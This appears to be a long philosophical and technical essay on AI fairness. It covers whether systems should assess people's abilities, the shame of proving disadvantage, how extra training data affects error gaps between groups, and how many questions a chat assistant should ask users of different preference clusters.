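A music school has to compare its applicants' talents, and few people think this wrongs them. Critics argue that if respect doesn't always require opacity, or restraint in assessing people's abilities, it can't explain why we should treat people as equals. Carter (2022), in *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect*, replies that opacity is appropriate only in some contexts, which are also those where we tend to favour treating people as equals.

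This match helps explain existing practices, but it isn't enough by itself to classify a new one. People who disagree about whether lending software should treat applicants as equals will probably also disagree about whether it should treat them as opaque. It helps to ask what the system is for.

A chat assistant mostly serves goals that its user has chosen, so it should usually limit what it tries to learn about her. If she asks for a summary of a medical paper, the assistant can write it, but it should not estimate her intelligence from her spelling and simplify the summary to match. It would be different if she asked it to teach her statistics, because teaching well requires checking what she understands.

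A doctor's tool has to examine people closely, but a scan of a patient's lungs doesn't rank her as an agent. Some medical questions do concern agency. Cholbi says a psychiatrist assessing a patient's mental capacity must look behind what the patient says. But that exception is narrow, and it wouldn't obviously cover a tool that predicted which patients lacked the willpower to finish a course of treatment and advised doctors not to offer it to them.

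Lenders are the hardest to classify. Their job is to treat applicants differently, which suggests that evaluating them is appropriate, and an applicant's income and debts reveal little about her capacities. But two years of bank transactions can show how often she gambles and how soon after payday she runs out of money, and a model could turn these facts into something close to a self-control score.

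The lender could try to stick to outward conduct by counting only whether she paid her rent and bills. This would partly reconcile Carter with Eidelson, who wants decision-makers to consider how people have used their autonomy. But outward conduct is hard to separate from inner traits here, because a record of paying bills predicts repayment partly by reflecting self-control.

The limits also depend on who is lending. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, distinguishes two accounts of who owes opacity respect. On the "state only" account, only the state owes it to citizens, so a commercial bank could evaluate applicants as it liked. On the "twofold" account, individuals must also decline to judge one another's basic capacities as agents, and the state must decline to judge certain less basic ones as well. A government lender would therefore face tighter limits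 than a private one. But a bank that decides which families can buy homes has far more power than most individuals, which is a reason to hold it to a standard closer to the state's.

### Having to prove that one is worse off

Attempts to help disadvantaged people can also require close judgements about them. Luck egalitarians believe that an inequality is unfair when the people with less aren't responsible for having less. *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?* (Firth 2013) illustrates this with Will Kymlicka's example of two equally able people with equally good plots of land. One gardens and becomes rich, while the other plays tennis and becomes poor. Luck egalitarians wouldn't make the gardener compensate the tennis player. But they think the state should help someone who is poor because she was born without talents that employers will pay for. To tell these cases apart, the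 state has to assess people's talents.

In *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, Wolff (1998) objects to making people who are out of work when jobs are plentiful show that they lack the ability to do those jobs before they can get benefits. In a passage Firth quotes, Wolff says that such a person must "make out a convincing case that one is a failure", which he calls a shameful revelation. He thinks the state shouldn't undermine its citizens' self-respect, so he concludes that fairness and respect are likely to conflict even in an ideal egalitarian society, and that this is a reason to prefer unconditional benefits. The state would then support some people who play tennis instead of working, which is less fair, but it wouldn't need to ask anyone why they had no job.

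Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, makes a related complaint. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends compensation cheques with letters of explanation. The letter to the untalented says that they have little to offer, and that more productive people will share what their superior abilities have produced. Anderson argues that even without the letters, the policy would rest on pity, because people would receive help on the grounds that they were inferior to others.

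Anderson also objects to the inquiries themselves. Suppose a soldier takes up smoking in the army and later gets lung cancer. To decide whether the state should pay for his treatment, officials would have to judge whether he should have resisted more strongly, given peer pressure, the stress of combat and his later chances to quit. Anderson considers such judgements disrespectful. She adds that they encourage people to present themselves as helpless, since those who accept responsibility for their problems get nothing.

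Wolff's objection is much weaker when software does the learning, but Anderson's is not. Suppose an agency infers from existing records who lacks marketable talents, and pays them automatically. This may spare recipients shame, since they don't have to argue that they are failures. But it doesn't show them more respect, because the agency still classes some citizens as inferior, and does so without giving them the chance to refuse.

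### Whether such facts have to be shameful

Firth replies to Wolff that people in an ideal egalitarian society wouldn't be ashamed of lacking talent. Her argument relies on the view that emotions include beliefs, as fear includes a belief that there is danger. Shame, on this view, includes the belief that one lacks a quality needed to have value as a person, in some deep sense. Someone may badly want to sing well and regret that she can't, without being ashamed, because she doesn't think it makes her worth less. In an ideal egalitarian society, people would firmly believe that nobody's worth depends on the talents the market rewards, so they could tell the state that they lacked those talents without losing self-respect.

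One objection is that many people already say they believe this and would still be ashamed. Firth answers that they don't fully believe it. She compares them to Mary, who insists that her partner is faithful but gets jealous whenever he comes home late. Her answer is plausible, but it makes her claim hard to test, since any remaining shame in a more equal society would count as evidence that its members weren't yet egalitarian enough.

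Another objection, from Timothy Hinton, is that a successful career would still matter to people in an equal society, so discovering that they couldn't have one would still hurt. Firth responds that unconditional benefits wouldn't give anyone a career either. Someone who knows why employers keep rejecting her can at least stop applying and find something else worth doing.

Firth accepts that people today would be ashamed, and that it is sometimes best to give up a little fairness to preserve respect. But she wants us to remember that something is lost when we do, and to try to change attitudes. She points to disability campaigners who ask openly for support and aren't ashamed to need it. Changing attitudes is sensible but slow, so an agency designing a benefits form this year has to assume that its applicants will feel much as people do now.

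The agency can still make disclosure less unpleasant. Firth reports that Wolff's later work considers combining sensitive interviews with counselling. She adds that embarrassment depends on who is present and is much milder in front of an appropriate person, such as a gynaecologist. Some people might therefore find it easier to enter a fact into a form than to tell an official. Firth doubts that this would help with shame, which people can feel even when alone.

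Her reply also leaves out much of what lenders want to know, because it covers natural talents but not traits such as laziness, for which she holds people responsible. A judgement about an applicant's self-control is more like Anderson's case of the smoker. But some poorly known people have nothing shameful to reveal, such as the banker whose credit file is empty because she has just moved abroad.

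### Wishes and abilities

Carter's restraint applies to evaluating people's capacities, so it doesn't forbid learning their preferences. An assistant that learns a traveller likes tram depots, for example, hasn't ranked him against anyone.

Cholbi's view goes further, because he thinks we have especially strong reasons to defer to what people say about their own values, preferences and character. But it still allows the assistant to ask. In most contexts, Cholbi says, respect means treating people according to what they choose to present to us, and the traveller chooses to present his answer. Guessing from his private messages is more like Cholbi's example of searching a neighbour's rubbish for signs of a drinking problem. Respect therefore favours asking over inferring, even when inferring would be more accurate and less trouble for everyone.

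Respect also limits what an assistant may do with what it learns. Cholbi thinks respect can require us to set aside good evidence that someone is about to choose unwisely even by their own standards. An assistant that expected the traveller to be bored by the third depot could perhaps say so, but it shouldn't quietly replace the depot with a museum.

### When refusing means worse service

The objection may still apply when people choose to share facts about themselves. Wolff's claimant also has a choice, since she can keep her failures to herself and go without the money. Bennett asks whether offenders who refuse a supposedly voluntary treatment would face consequences such as a longer sentence or the loss of parole. Anderson, discussing markets, makes the general point that a free choice among some options doesn't justify offering people only those options.

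Sometimes an assistant can't avoid giving worse service to people who withhold information. A traveller who won't describe his tastes gets an ordinary itinerary because the assistant has little else to go on. This isn't a penalty, as refusing to plan any trip until he let it read his email would be. A rough test for a penalty is whether people who decline end up worse off than if nobody had asked.

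A lender can fail this test without threatening anyone. The earlier lender counts applicants' interests as well as its own, so it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. Suppose ten people with thin files apply. Five have a 95% chance of repaying and five have a 45% chance, but the lender can't tell which are which. It treats each as having a 70% chance and lends to all ten.

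Now suppose the lender invites the applicants to share their bank transactions. Four of the five good risks agree. The fifth refuses because her transactions include payments to a therapist, and the five poor risks refuse as well. The average chance of repayment among the six who refused is about 53%, so the lender turns them all down. The fifth good risk would have received a loan if nobody had asked. The lender's rule hasn't changed, but her refusal now looks suspicious because the other four good risks agreed to share.

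The lender could promise not to count silence against applicants and keep lending to all ten, but this would be expensive. On the earlier figures, which include the borrower's gains and losses as well as the bank's, a loan to a good risk is worth $212.50 on average and a loan to a poor risk loses $162.50. Lending to all ten is therefore worth $250 in total, compared with $850 for lending only to the four who shared. Accepting other evidence, such as rent receipts, would be better. If the receipts identified the fifth good risk, she could keep her therapy private and the total would rise to $1,062.50.

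Consent is most convincing when people who refuse still have a decent alternative. A traveller who doesn't want to share personal information with an AI can buy a guidebook instead, but someone who needs a home loan or medical care may have to reveal whatever the provider asks for.

### When a system assumes the wrong thing

A system that declines to look closely at people still has to treat them somehow, and may treat them as something they are not. Cholbi recognises that this looks like disrespect, since to disrespect someone is to treat them as if they weren't who they are. He answers that we owe people respect because they are rational agents, which we can recognise without knowing their particular interests. On this view, an assistant that sends the traveller to the cathedral has made a mistake, but it fails to respect him only if it ignores what he has said he wants.

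*Respect as an Object of Equal Distribution?* contrasts Carter's account of respect with Galeotti's, in which equal respect means recognising each person as an individual. By Galeotti's standard, giving the traveller the average visitor's itinerary without asking could be a small failure of respect.

Wrong assumptions about ability are more serious on any of these accounts. Suppose a hospital's software transcribes a patient's slurred speech so badly that her doctor thinks she is confused and asks her son to make her decisions. The hospital has wrongly placed her below Carter's threshold, and opacity respect can't protect her until somebody corrects the mistake. In this case, respect requires the hospital to find out more. If recordings of other people with slurred speech would make the transcripts accurate, the hospital could do much of this without inquiring further into the patient herself.

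## Whether collecting more data narrows the gap

Recordings of other people with slurred speech would help the patient only if they made the software better at understanding her. Any duty to collect data assumes that the data will help. It often does, but how much it helps varies greatly, and new data can even make a system worse for the people its developer wanted to help.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its developer adds training examples. Chen and colleagues describe it with a formula that fits many kinds of model, including neural networks:

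error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of examples. The first term is the error that more examples can remove, where α sets its size and β sets how fast it shrinks. The last term, δ, is the error from noise and statistical bias that would remain even with unlimited data.

Suppose α is 2, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. With 100 people in the sample, the error is 2/√100 + 0.1 = 0.30. With 400 people it is 0.20, and with 10,000 it is 0.12. The first 300 extra people reduce the error by 0.10, and the next 9,600 reduce it by only 0.08. The error stays above 0.10 however large the sample is.

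To halve the removable part of the error, a developer needs 2^(1/β) times as many examples, which is 4 times as many if the exponent β is 0.5 but 32 times as many if it is 0.2. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, estimated that β was about 0.2 for telling malignant lesions from benign ones among patients aged 55 or over in a collection of skin photographs. A clinic with 1,000 photographs of older patients would then need 32,000 to halve that part of the error.

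Each group has its own curve, and the error gap is the distance between the curves. Say group A has the curve above, while group B has an α of 3 and a δ of 0.06:

| People sampled from each group | Error, group A | Error, group B | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.06, B worse off |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01, B worse off |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03, A worse off |

Both groups do better with every increase in the sample, but a developer who looked only at the gap between them would think the system had become less fair as the sample grew from 400 to 10,000 people.

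A small sample also makes it hard to tell where a curve will end, because the removable error is still large enough to obscure δ. Suppose a developer has measured only the errors of 0.30 at 100 people and 0.20 at 400. The original curve fits these points, but so does a curve with a δ of zero, an α of about 1.15 and a β of about 0.29. The first predicts an error of 0.12 at 10,000 people and the second predicts 0.08. If the first curve is right, the developer will soon need new facts about people, but if the second is right, it can keep reducing the error by sampling more people.

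### Whose examples help whom

Chen and colleagues' formula relates a group's error to the number of examples from that group. But most systems use one model for everybody, so other people's data may help too. Rolf and colleagues add a term for this:

error_g = σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of examples from group g, and n is the total across all groups. In speech recognition, for example, anyone's recordings can help the software learn which English words tend to follow one another, but it needs recordings of Vietnamese speakers to learn how they pronounce those words.

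Suppose that for one group σ² is 1, τ² is 2, both exponents are 0.5 and δ is 0.05, and that 100 of the 10,000 examples come from that group. Its error is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.17. Adding 300 examples from the group would cut this to about 0.12. Adding 300 from everybody else instead would leave it at about 0.17.

When Rolf and colleagues fitted such curves to five datasets, the balance between the two terms varied a lot. In a task that classified pictures by whether their subject travels by air or by land, pictures of animals did almost nothing to reduce the error on vehicles, and vice versa. But in the Adult census data, the error for women hardly depended on the number of women in the sample. A tenfold increase in that number would have reduced the part of the error tied to women's data by about 4%.

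A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many examples to take from each group. Rolf and colleagues prove that, if the exponents are the same for every group, the lowest average error across the whole population comes from giving each group this share of the sample:

share_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / the sum of the same quantity over all groups

where γ_g is the group's share of the population. If a group makes up 10% of the population, is as hard to learn about as everyone else, and p is 0.5, it should supply about 19% of the examples. In a sample that simply mirrored the population, one more example from this group would reduce the average error three times as much as one more from the majority, because the developer has so few to begin with.

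Although this developer wants only the lowest average error and gives the small group no special priority, it should sample the group at nearly twice its share of the population. So a developer can't defend a sample with few minority members merely by saying that they are a small part of the market.

But the rule doesn't produce equal error. Out of 10,000 examples, about 1,900 would come from the small group and 8,100 from the majority, which leaves the small group with about twice as much removable error from the first term. A group with 0.1% of the population would get ten times its share and still supply only about 100 examples. Someone who accepts predictive justice would probably want to sample small groups more heavily than this rule does.

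Giving a small group a larger share of the training data may raise the average error very little. Rolf and colleagues kept the size of each training sample fixed and varied the mix of groups. Over a wide middle range of mixes, the average error barely changed, while the errors of particular groups sometimes changed considerably. In the two image tasks, the average error rose sharply when one of the groups fell below about 10% or 20% of the sample.

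They also tried giving more weight to the few examples the developer already has, instead of collecting more. This helped most when a group had very few examples, but it helped less than starting with a good mix of data. It had little effect in two of the datasets and increased the error in a third.

### Deciding whom to sample next

A developer doesn't know the curves before it starts, but it can estimate them from a pilot. Rolf and colleagues tested this on book reviews, predicting a reader's rating from the text. They took 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books, fitted the curves, and used them to choose the mix for a larger sample. On average, the worse-served genre had a lower error with this mix than when they sampled the genres equally or in proportion to their numbers, and the overall error was no higher.

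But the advice was very unstable. Across ten repeats of the pilot, the recommended share of one genre in a new sample of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%. The pilot used 5,000 reviews, which is more samples than many developers could collect from people with a rare accent.

A simpler method doesn't need to predict anything. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, propose always sampling from the group that the current model serves worst:

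1. Train a first model on whatever data is available.
2. Measure its error for each group on a separate set of people.
3. Take a new example from the group with the highest error and use it to update the model.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the budget runs out.

The "min-max" goal is to make the highest error of any group as low as possible. Unlike a goal of equal error, it gives no reason to make the model worse for one group unless doing so helps the worst-served group.

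For some simple kinds of model, such as linear and logistic regression, Abernethy and colleagues prove that a version of the method that averages the models from all the steps approaches this goal. The remaining distance has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so four times as many steps halve it. The other comes from mistakes in measuring each group's error, and depends on how many people the smallest group has in the separate set. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the method is most needed, when the developer has hardly any data on one of the groups.

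In a test of predicting which diabetes patients would return to hospital, Abernethy and colleagues' method reduced the error for the two oldest age groups, compared with ordinary training. In two smaller tests, the error fell for the worst-served group but usually rose for the others. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, a 2021 paper on a related method, reports comparable results for the two methods after careful tuning. Abernethy and colleagues drew their examples from existing datasets, so their tests show what happens when there are more people to sample, but not how hard it is to find them.

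The method can also waste its whole budget. Suppose group A has an error of 0.25, all of it noise, while group B has an error of 0.20, of which more examples could remove 0.15. Because A's error is always higher, the method samples from group A at every step, and neither group benefits. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest sometimes sampling from the whole population instead. This gives group B some new examples, but the developer still spends much of its budget on group A.

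Sampling from the group whose error is falling fastest would be better, and it applies the economical view to training data. But the developer would again have to estimate learning curves, and the estimates would be as unstable as they were in the pilot. A reasonable compromise is to start with the worst-served group and stop when a few batches of examples have not reduced its error.

### Three cases from 2018

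Chen and colleagues' evidence that data collection reduces unfairness comes from three case studies. They trained models on small and large portions of existing datasets rather than collecting new data, and in some cases extrapolated the trends to larger samples.

The first study used the Adult data, where a missed positive is someone who earns over $50,000 but whom the model classifies as earning less. When the training sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in missed positives between men and women fell by 40%, with no loss of accuracy for either sex.

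Chen and colleagues estimated that even with unlimited data, a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain in missed positives and about 8 points in false positives (lower earners whom the model puts above $50,000). The model they built from most of the dataset already had a false positive gap of about 8 points, since it made this mistake for 11% of lower-earning men and 3% of lower-earning women. By their estimates, data on more people of the same kind would not narrow that gap.

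Chen and colleagues then looked for groups where new facts might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the women who earned over $50,000 but only 16% of the men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. They suggest that the recorded facts may explain managers' pay better for men, in which case dividing "manager" into more specific jobs could help. This would mean asking 12% of the sample one more question, a much smaller burden than a longer form for everybody.

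The second study used clinical notes on 25,879 adults in Boston to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Larger groups did not always have lower error. White patients made up 71% of the sample, but error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3%. As the sample grew, error fell for every ethnic group, and some of the gaps between groups narrowed.

The gaps between ethnic groups were much larger among patients with particular illnesses than in the overall figures. For cancer patients, the error ranged from 0.12 to 0.30, and for heart patients from 0.05 to 0.20. A hospital could use these differences to decide where to look first. But the study doesn't show whether the hospital should add more cancer patients to the sample or record more about the ones it has.

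In the third study, Chen and colleagues predicted ratings from book reviews. The average squared error was 0.22 for books by men and 0.36 for books by women. Their projections suggested that collecting more reviews of books by the less-represented gender might eliminate the gap.

Together, the cases support the claim that more examples of the same kind can narrow a gap substantially, though how much of it remains depends on the task. They are weaker evidence of the size of the remaining gap, which was estimated by extending curves beyond the available data.

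### Filling in credit files

Adding more borrowers to the training sample may not help an applicant with a thin file at all. Blattner and Nelson tested this with US credit records, measuring how well a widely used credit score ranked mortgage applicants by risk. To include rejected applicants, they looked at whether applicants later fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. The score was 7% less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

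They then built their own models from the same kind of records and tried two remedies that would work if the model or the sample were causing the accuracy gap. They fitted a separate model for each group and reweighted the data so that each group counted equally. Neither meaningfully changed the gap.

The contents of the files mattered much more. Blattner and Nelson measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score's accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also more likely to have a past default and less likely to have a mortgage on file, both of which are associated with less accurate scores. Such differences explained 46% to 53% of the accuracy gaps.

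Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender to estimate the value of better information. The lender sees a credit score and a second signal that represents everything else it knows about an applicant. It combines these with the group average, much as Phelps's employer does, and lends to applicants whose combined estimate is above a cut-off. The researchers estimated the model partly from loans that banks made shortly before regulators examined their lending in poorer areas. Banks approve more applicants at such times, so these loans show how risky borrowers near the cut-off are.

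In this model, the errors in minority applicants' credit scores were typically 2.2 times as large as those in other applicants' scores. Making the scores equally precise raised the approval rate for minority applicants by 8 percentage points, from about 35%, and closed about half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from approving people whom a fully informed lender would have approved.

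This result comes from a model, not a trial of lenders using better scores. The effect was also much smaller for low-income applicants, another disadvantaged group. Equal precision raised their approval rate by only 0.8 percentage points, partly because better scores also led the modelled lender to reject people it had wrongly approved.

The model assumes that scores could become equally precise, but differences in the files explain only about half of the gap in accuracy. Much of the rest concerns people with no past default, and Blattner and Nelson suspect that some of it reflects lives that are harder to predict, for example because incomes are less stable. If so, a bank could complete the applicant's file and still predict her repayment less accurately than a richer applicant's.

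Not every new fact helps. When Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files often leave out, the accuracy gaps didn't shrink. But when they limited the modelled lender to the credit score, the gap in mistaken rejections widened, so the other facts that lenders already collect seem to protect some applicants. A bank considering asking for two years of transactions should first test with a small number of volunteers whether the transaction data improves its estimates.

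### Borrowing data from other hospitals

A hospital that has treated few Black patients can't quickly find a thousand more. It may be able to borrow records from other hospitals. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested how well this works in intensive care. (Irene Chen, one of the three, was also the lead author of the 2018 study.)

Researchers used records from 12 US hospitals, each with more than 2,000 patients. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital, retrained the model, and measured how accuracy had changed for each ethnic group. For comparison, they also tried adding 1,000 more patients from the same hospital.

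Adding data had inconsistent effects. At one hospital, extra data from any source made a simple model more accurate overall and for both white and Black patients, but less accurate for patients recorded as "Other". At another, extra data improved accuracy overall and for white patients, but accuracy for Black and "Other" patients sometimes fell sharply. This could happen even when the extra patients came from the same hospital.

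Tan and colleagues then checked whether a hospital could pick a good source in advance. With the simple model, none of the obvious rules worked reliably:

- Choosing data that raised a group's share of the sample didn't reliably improve accuracy for that group.
- Nor did choosing the source with the most patients from the group.
- Choosing the source whose patients most resembled the hospital's own didn't reliably help either.

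All three rules did help Black patients when the researchers used a more complex model, but not the other groups.

Accuracy tracked how closely the model's predicted rate of the outcome matched the actual rate in the group. Suppose the outcome is death, and 10% of a group's patients die at one hospital while 30% die at another. If the records don't show why, a model trained on equal numbers of these patients from each hospital may predict death for about 20% of the group. At the first hospital, it will be wrong for at least 10% of them, so its accuracy can't exceed 90%. Borrowed data helped when it brought the predicted rate closer to the actual one.

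This explains a good deal, but the rule is awkward to apply because the hospital has to know how often the outcome occurs among its own patients from the group. If it has treated very few of them, it can only estimate that rate roughly.

The researchers also tried recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's probabilities to make it better calibrated. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the best, the median and the worst source of data:

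| Source added | Recalibrated? | Black patients | "Other" patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | No | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best | Yes | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Median | No | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Median | Yes | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst | No | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst | Yes | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that well-chosen data and recalibration generally work best together. This holds for white patients, who gained from recalibration whichever source the hospital added, but less well for the two minority groups. With the best source, Black patients did slightly better without recalibration. With the worst source, recalibration made results even worse for both minority groups. This may be because recalibration relied on only 200 further patients, and most patients at 11 of the 12 hospitals are white.

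Some of the erratic results may be chance. At one hospital, 42 of 2,529 patients are Black, so a test on 400 patients would include about seven of them. One more correct prediction would raise accuracy for Black patients by about 14 percentage points. Tan and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging over five splits of the data, but many of the changes for small groups are still uncertain. The "best" source was also chosen using the test results, so a hospital choosing in advance would usually do worse.

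Even so, the study limits the 2018 claim to cases where new data come from the same population as the old, as the earlier work's learning curves assume. Another 1,000 patients from the same hospital should, on average, improve its model as the curve predicts. Patients from elsewhere also enlarge the sample, but they change what the model learns, and the harm from that can outweigh the benefit of more data. For people who are poorly represented in existing data, often nobody has more data from the same population, so somebody would have to create it, for instance by paying speakers to make recordings.

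### When a group's share hardly matters

The usual explanation for an error gap is that the training data contains too few people from the worse-served group. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's training examples from each of seven datasets, which covered subjects such as income, credit, reoffending, chest X-rays and skin conditions. They then tested the models on samples that still included the group. Their main measure was the gap between groups in true positive rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly identifies.

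In most cases the gap hardly changed, even when the training data contained nobody from the disadvantaged group. The clearest exceptions were the gap between the sexes in the Adult data, which rose from 0.08 to 0.21, and in the X-ray data, where it rose from 0.01 to 0.06. But with only a fifth of the women in the Adult data, the gap was 0.09, almost as small as with all of them. Removing all the unmarried people from the same data narrowed the gap between married and unmarried people.

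These results fit Rolf and colleagues' formula. If the same facts predict income in much the same way for men and women, a model can learn most of what it needs about women from data on men. A small number of examples of women can supply the rest, and further examples add little. Accents are probably different, because the relationship between sounds and words varies from one accent to another. A study of datasets like Adult therefore can't show that more recordings would be useless to a speech recogniser.

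*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, also from 2025, offers a way to predict how much changing a group's share of the data will help, based on how clearly the model's internal representation separates the groups. Such a test could spare people from having their data collected needlessly, but it also needs some data on each group, and its estimates are less reliable when samples are small.

In Ceccon and colleagues' tests, wrong labels widened the gap far more than missing people did. A label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The researchers took people in the disadvantaged group who had the outcome and labeled some of them as not having it in the training data. Mislabeling 20% of these people in the Adult data raised the gap between the sexes from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as removing every woman. Mislabeling all of them raised it to 0.55.

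The damage was usually greater when the other recorded facts revealed which group someone belonged to. A model can then learn the false pattern for one group while still predicting correctly for the other. When group membership was harder to infer, the false labels affected predictions for both groups, and the gap widened less.

This means that a developer that responds to an error gap by collecting more of the same records may not narrow it and could even widen it. Ceccon and colleagues found that, with 20% of the labels wrong, the gap was smaller in six of their eight comparisons when the training data left out the disadvantaged group altogether. Most of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance, but they are consistent with the earlier example of the hospital that used past spending to measure need, where more records of the same kind would not have corrected the mistake.

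Ceccon and colleagues warn developers not to treat these findings as a general excuse for neglecting inclusion, and *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* warns that people could use its test to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups. These warnings are fair, because a result about seven datasets doesn't excuse a company that has never checked its own system.

Ceccon and colleagues advise developers with only a little good data on a disadvantaged group to prioritize using it for testing over training. Suppose a hospital has reliable records of 500 patients from such a group, and its model is wrong for 20% of them. If the hospital tests the model on all 500, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. If it trains the model on 400 and tests it on the other 100, the margin is more than twice as wide, and the hospital may be unable to tell whether the training helped.

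## How many questions an assistant should ask, and of whom

A chat assistant can learn that a traveller likes tram depots by asking him, without needing a bigger dataset. But it can't tell beforehand that he is worth asking, and most travellers would rather just have their itinerary. Park and colleagues built a mathematical model that gives the best number of questions to ask before answering, and shows how that number changes with the importance we give to people who would otherwise do badly.

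### Two kinds of traveller

Suppose a trip involves n choices between two options, such as a museum or a restaurant for each free afternoon. Users fall into two clusters, one that tends to choose museums and one that tends to choose restaurants. Each of a user's preferences has a probability p of departing from their cluster's pattern. The assistant knows p and the size of each cluster, but not which cluster the user belongs to. It asks about k of the choices and guesses the rest. If B of its guesses are wrong, the user's utility is:

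utility = n − k − B

A right guess is therefore worth 1 to the user and a wrong guess is worth 0. Asking about a choice is also worth 0, because the bother of answering cancels the benefit of getting the right option.

The simplest case has ten choices and no departures from the pattern. Park and colleagues don't work through this case or the other ten-choice trips that follow, but their formula gives the numbers:

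| | Majority user | Minority user |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10 | 0 |
| One question | 9 | 9 |

If the assistant asks no questions, it gives everyone the majority's favourite plan. Asking one question reveals the user's cluster, so the other nine guesses are all correct.

If the minority is a share m of users, the average utility is 10(1 − m) without the question and 9 with it, so asking raises the average only if the minority is more than 10% of users. Below that, an assistant built to maximise the average won't ask, and minority users will get a plan that contains nothing they wanted.

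A longer trip lowers the bar. With 30 choices, the minority only has to exceed about 3.3%, because one answer settles 29 other choices.

Questions are less useful when people often depart from their cluster's pattern, because one answer then reveals less about their other preferences. If the clusters are the same size, guessing gets an average of 5 of the ten choices right. Suppose each preference departs from the pattern with probability p. After one question, each of the other nine preferences matches the answer if both follow the pattern or both depart from it, so the average is 9 × (p² + (1 − p)²). Asking therefore beats guessing only if p is below one-third.

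### Giving more weight to people who get less

Inequality aversion is a number saying how much more weight a gain gets when it goes to a worse-off person. Park and colleagues call it γ and use a standard formula from economics:

welfare = the average of utility^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

When γ is 0, welfare is just average utility. As γ rises, gains to people with low utility count for more, and as it grows without limit, only the worst outcomes matter. (At exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm of utility takes its place.)

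In the simplest case, a γ of 0.5 makes welfare proportional to the average square root of utility. One question gives everyone √9 = 3. Asking nothing gives majority users √10, or about 3.16, and minority users 0. The question is now worth asking if the minority is more than 5.1% of users. The same calculation for other values gives:

| γ | Minority share above which one question is best |
|---|---|
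| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.0% |
| 1 or more | any share at all |

This looks like an answer to the problem of small groups, where any fixed extra weight left some groups too small to be worth learning about. Here the weight grows without limit as a person's utility approaches zero, so the needs of even one person with nothing can outweigh a small inconvenience to everyone else.

But the answer depends on which outcome we count as worth zero. Suppose every plan also includes a decent hotel, which is worth 1 to everyone. Without a question, majority users now get 11 and minority users get 1, and with one question everyone gets 10. The question is then worth asking only if the minority exceeds 4.0% when γ is 1, or 1% when γ is 2. Neither the minority's tastes nor the burden of the question has changed. So whether a very small minority is entitled to a question can depend on whether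 we call a plan that doesn't suit them worthless or nearly worthless, which is hard to settle for a holiday.

### Mixed plans

An assistant can also hedge by planning some afternoons for each cluster. To maximise the average, it should work out which cluster the user probably belongs to and plan every afternoon for that cluster. But Park and colleagues show that an inequality-averse assistant may do better by hedging.

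Hedging is pointless in the simplest case. Moving one afternoon from the majority's taste to the minority's takes 1 from majority users, as much as asking the question does, but gives minority users only 1 instead of the 9 they would get if the assistant asked. Hedging becomes useful when people depart from the pattern, because the assistant can no longer infer everything else from one answer.

For example, suppose the two clusters are the same size and p is 0.1. These are some of the assistant's options for a trip with ten choices:

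| | Average utility | Users who get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No questions, ten museums | 5.0 | 17% |
| No questions, five museums and five restaurants | 5.0 | 0.0006% |
| One question, then follow the answer | 7.4 | 3.9% |
| Three questions, then follow the majority of the answers | 6.1 | 1.3% |

If the assistant can't ask anything, the mixed plan is clearly fairer than the all-museum plan and has the same average. Tossing a coin between ten museums and ten restaurants would give everyone an equal chance, but 17% of users would still get nothing. Park and colleagues' measure is based on what people end up with, not their chances, so randomising never improves the score.

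The mixture should also depend on users' answers, and Park and colleagues derive a formula for it under the most extreme inequality aversion. A user who chooses museums in answer to all four questions should get museums on five of the remaining six afternoons and a restaurant on the other. A user who chooses museums twice and restaurants twice should get three of each.

### Why more concern for the worst-off can mean fewer questions

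In Park and colleagues' model, the best number of questions for an assistant to ask rises and then falls as γ, the weight on badly served users, increases. With 25 choices, equal clusters and a p of 0.1, the best number is 4 when γ is 2, 6 when γ is 5, and 2 when γ is 10.

The rise occurs because more answers make the assistant less likely to put someone in the wrong cluster, which is what happens to most of the people who get nothing. In the table above, asking three questions instead of one reduces the number of people who get nothing by more than half.

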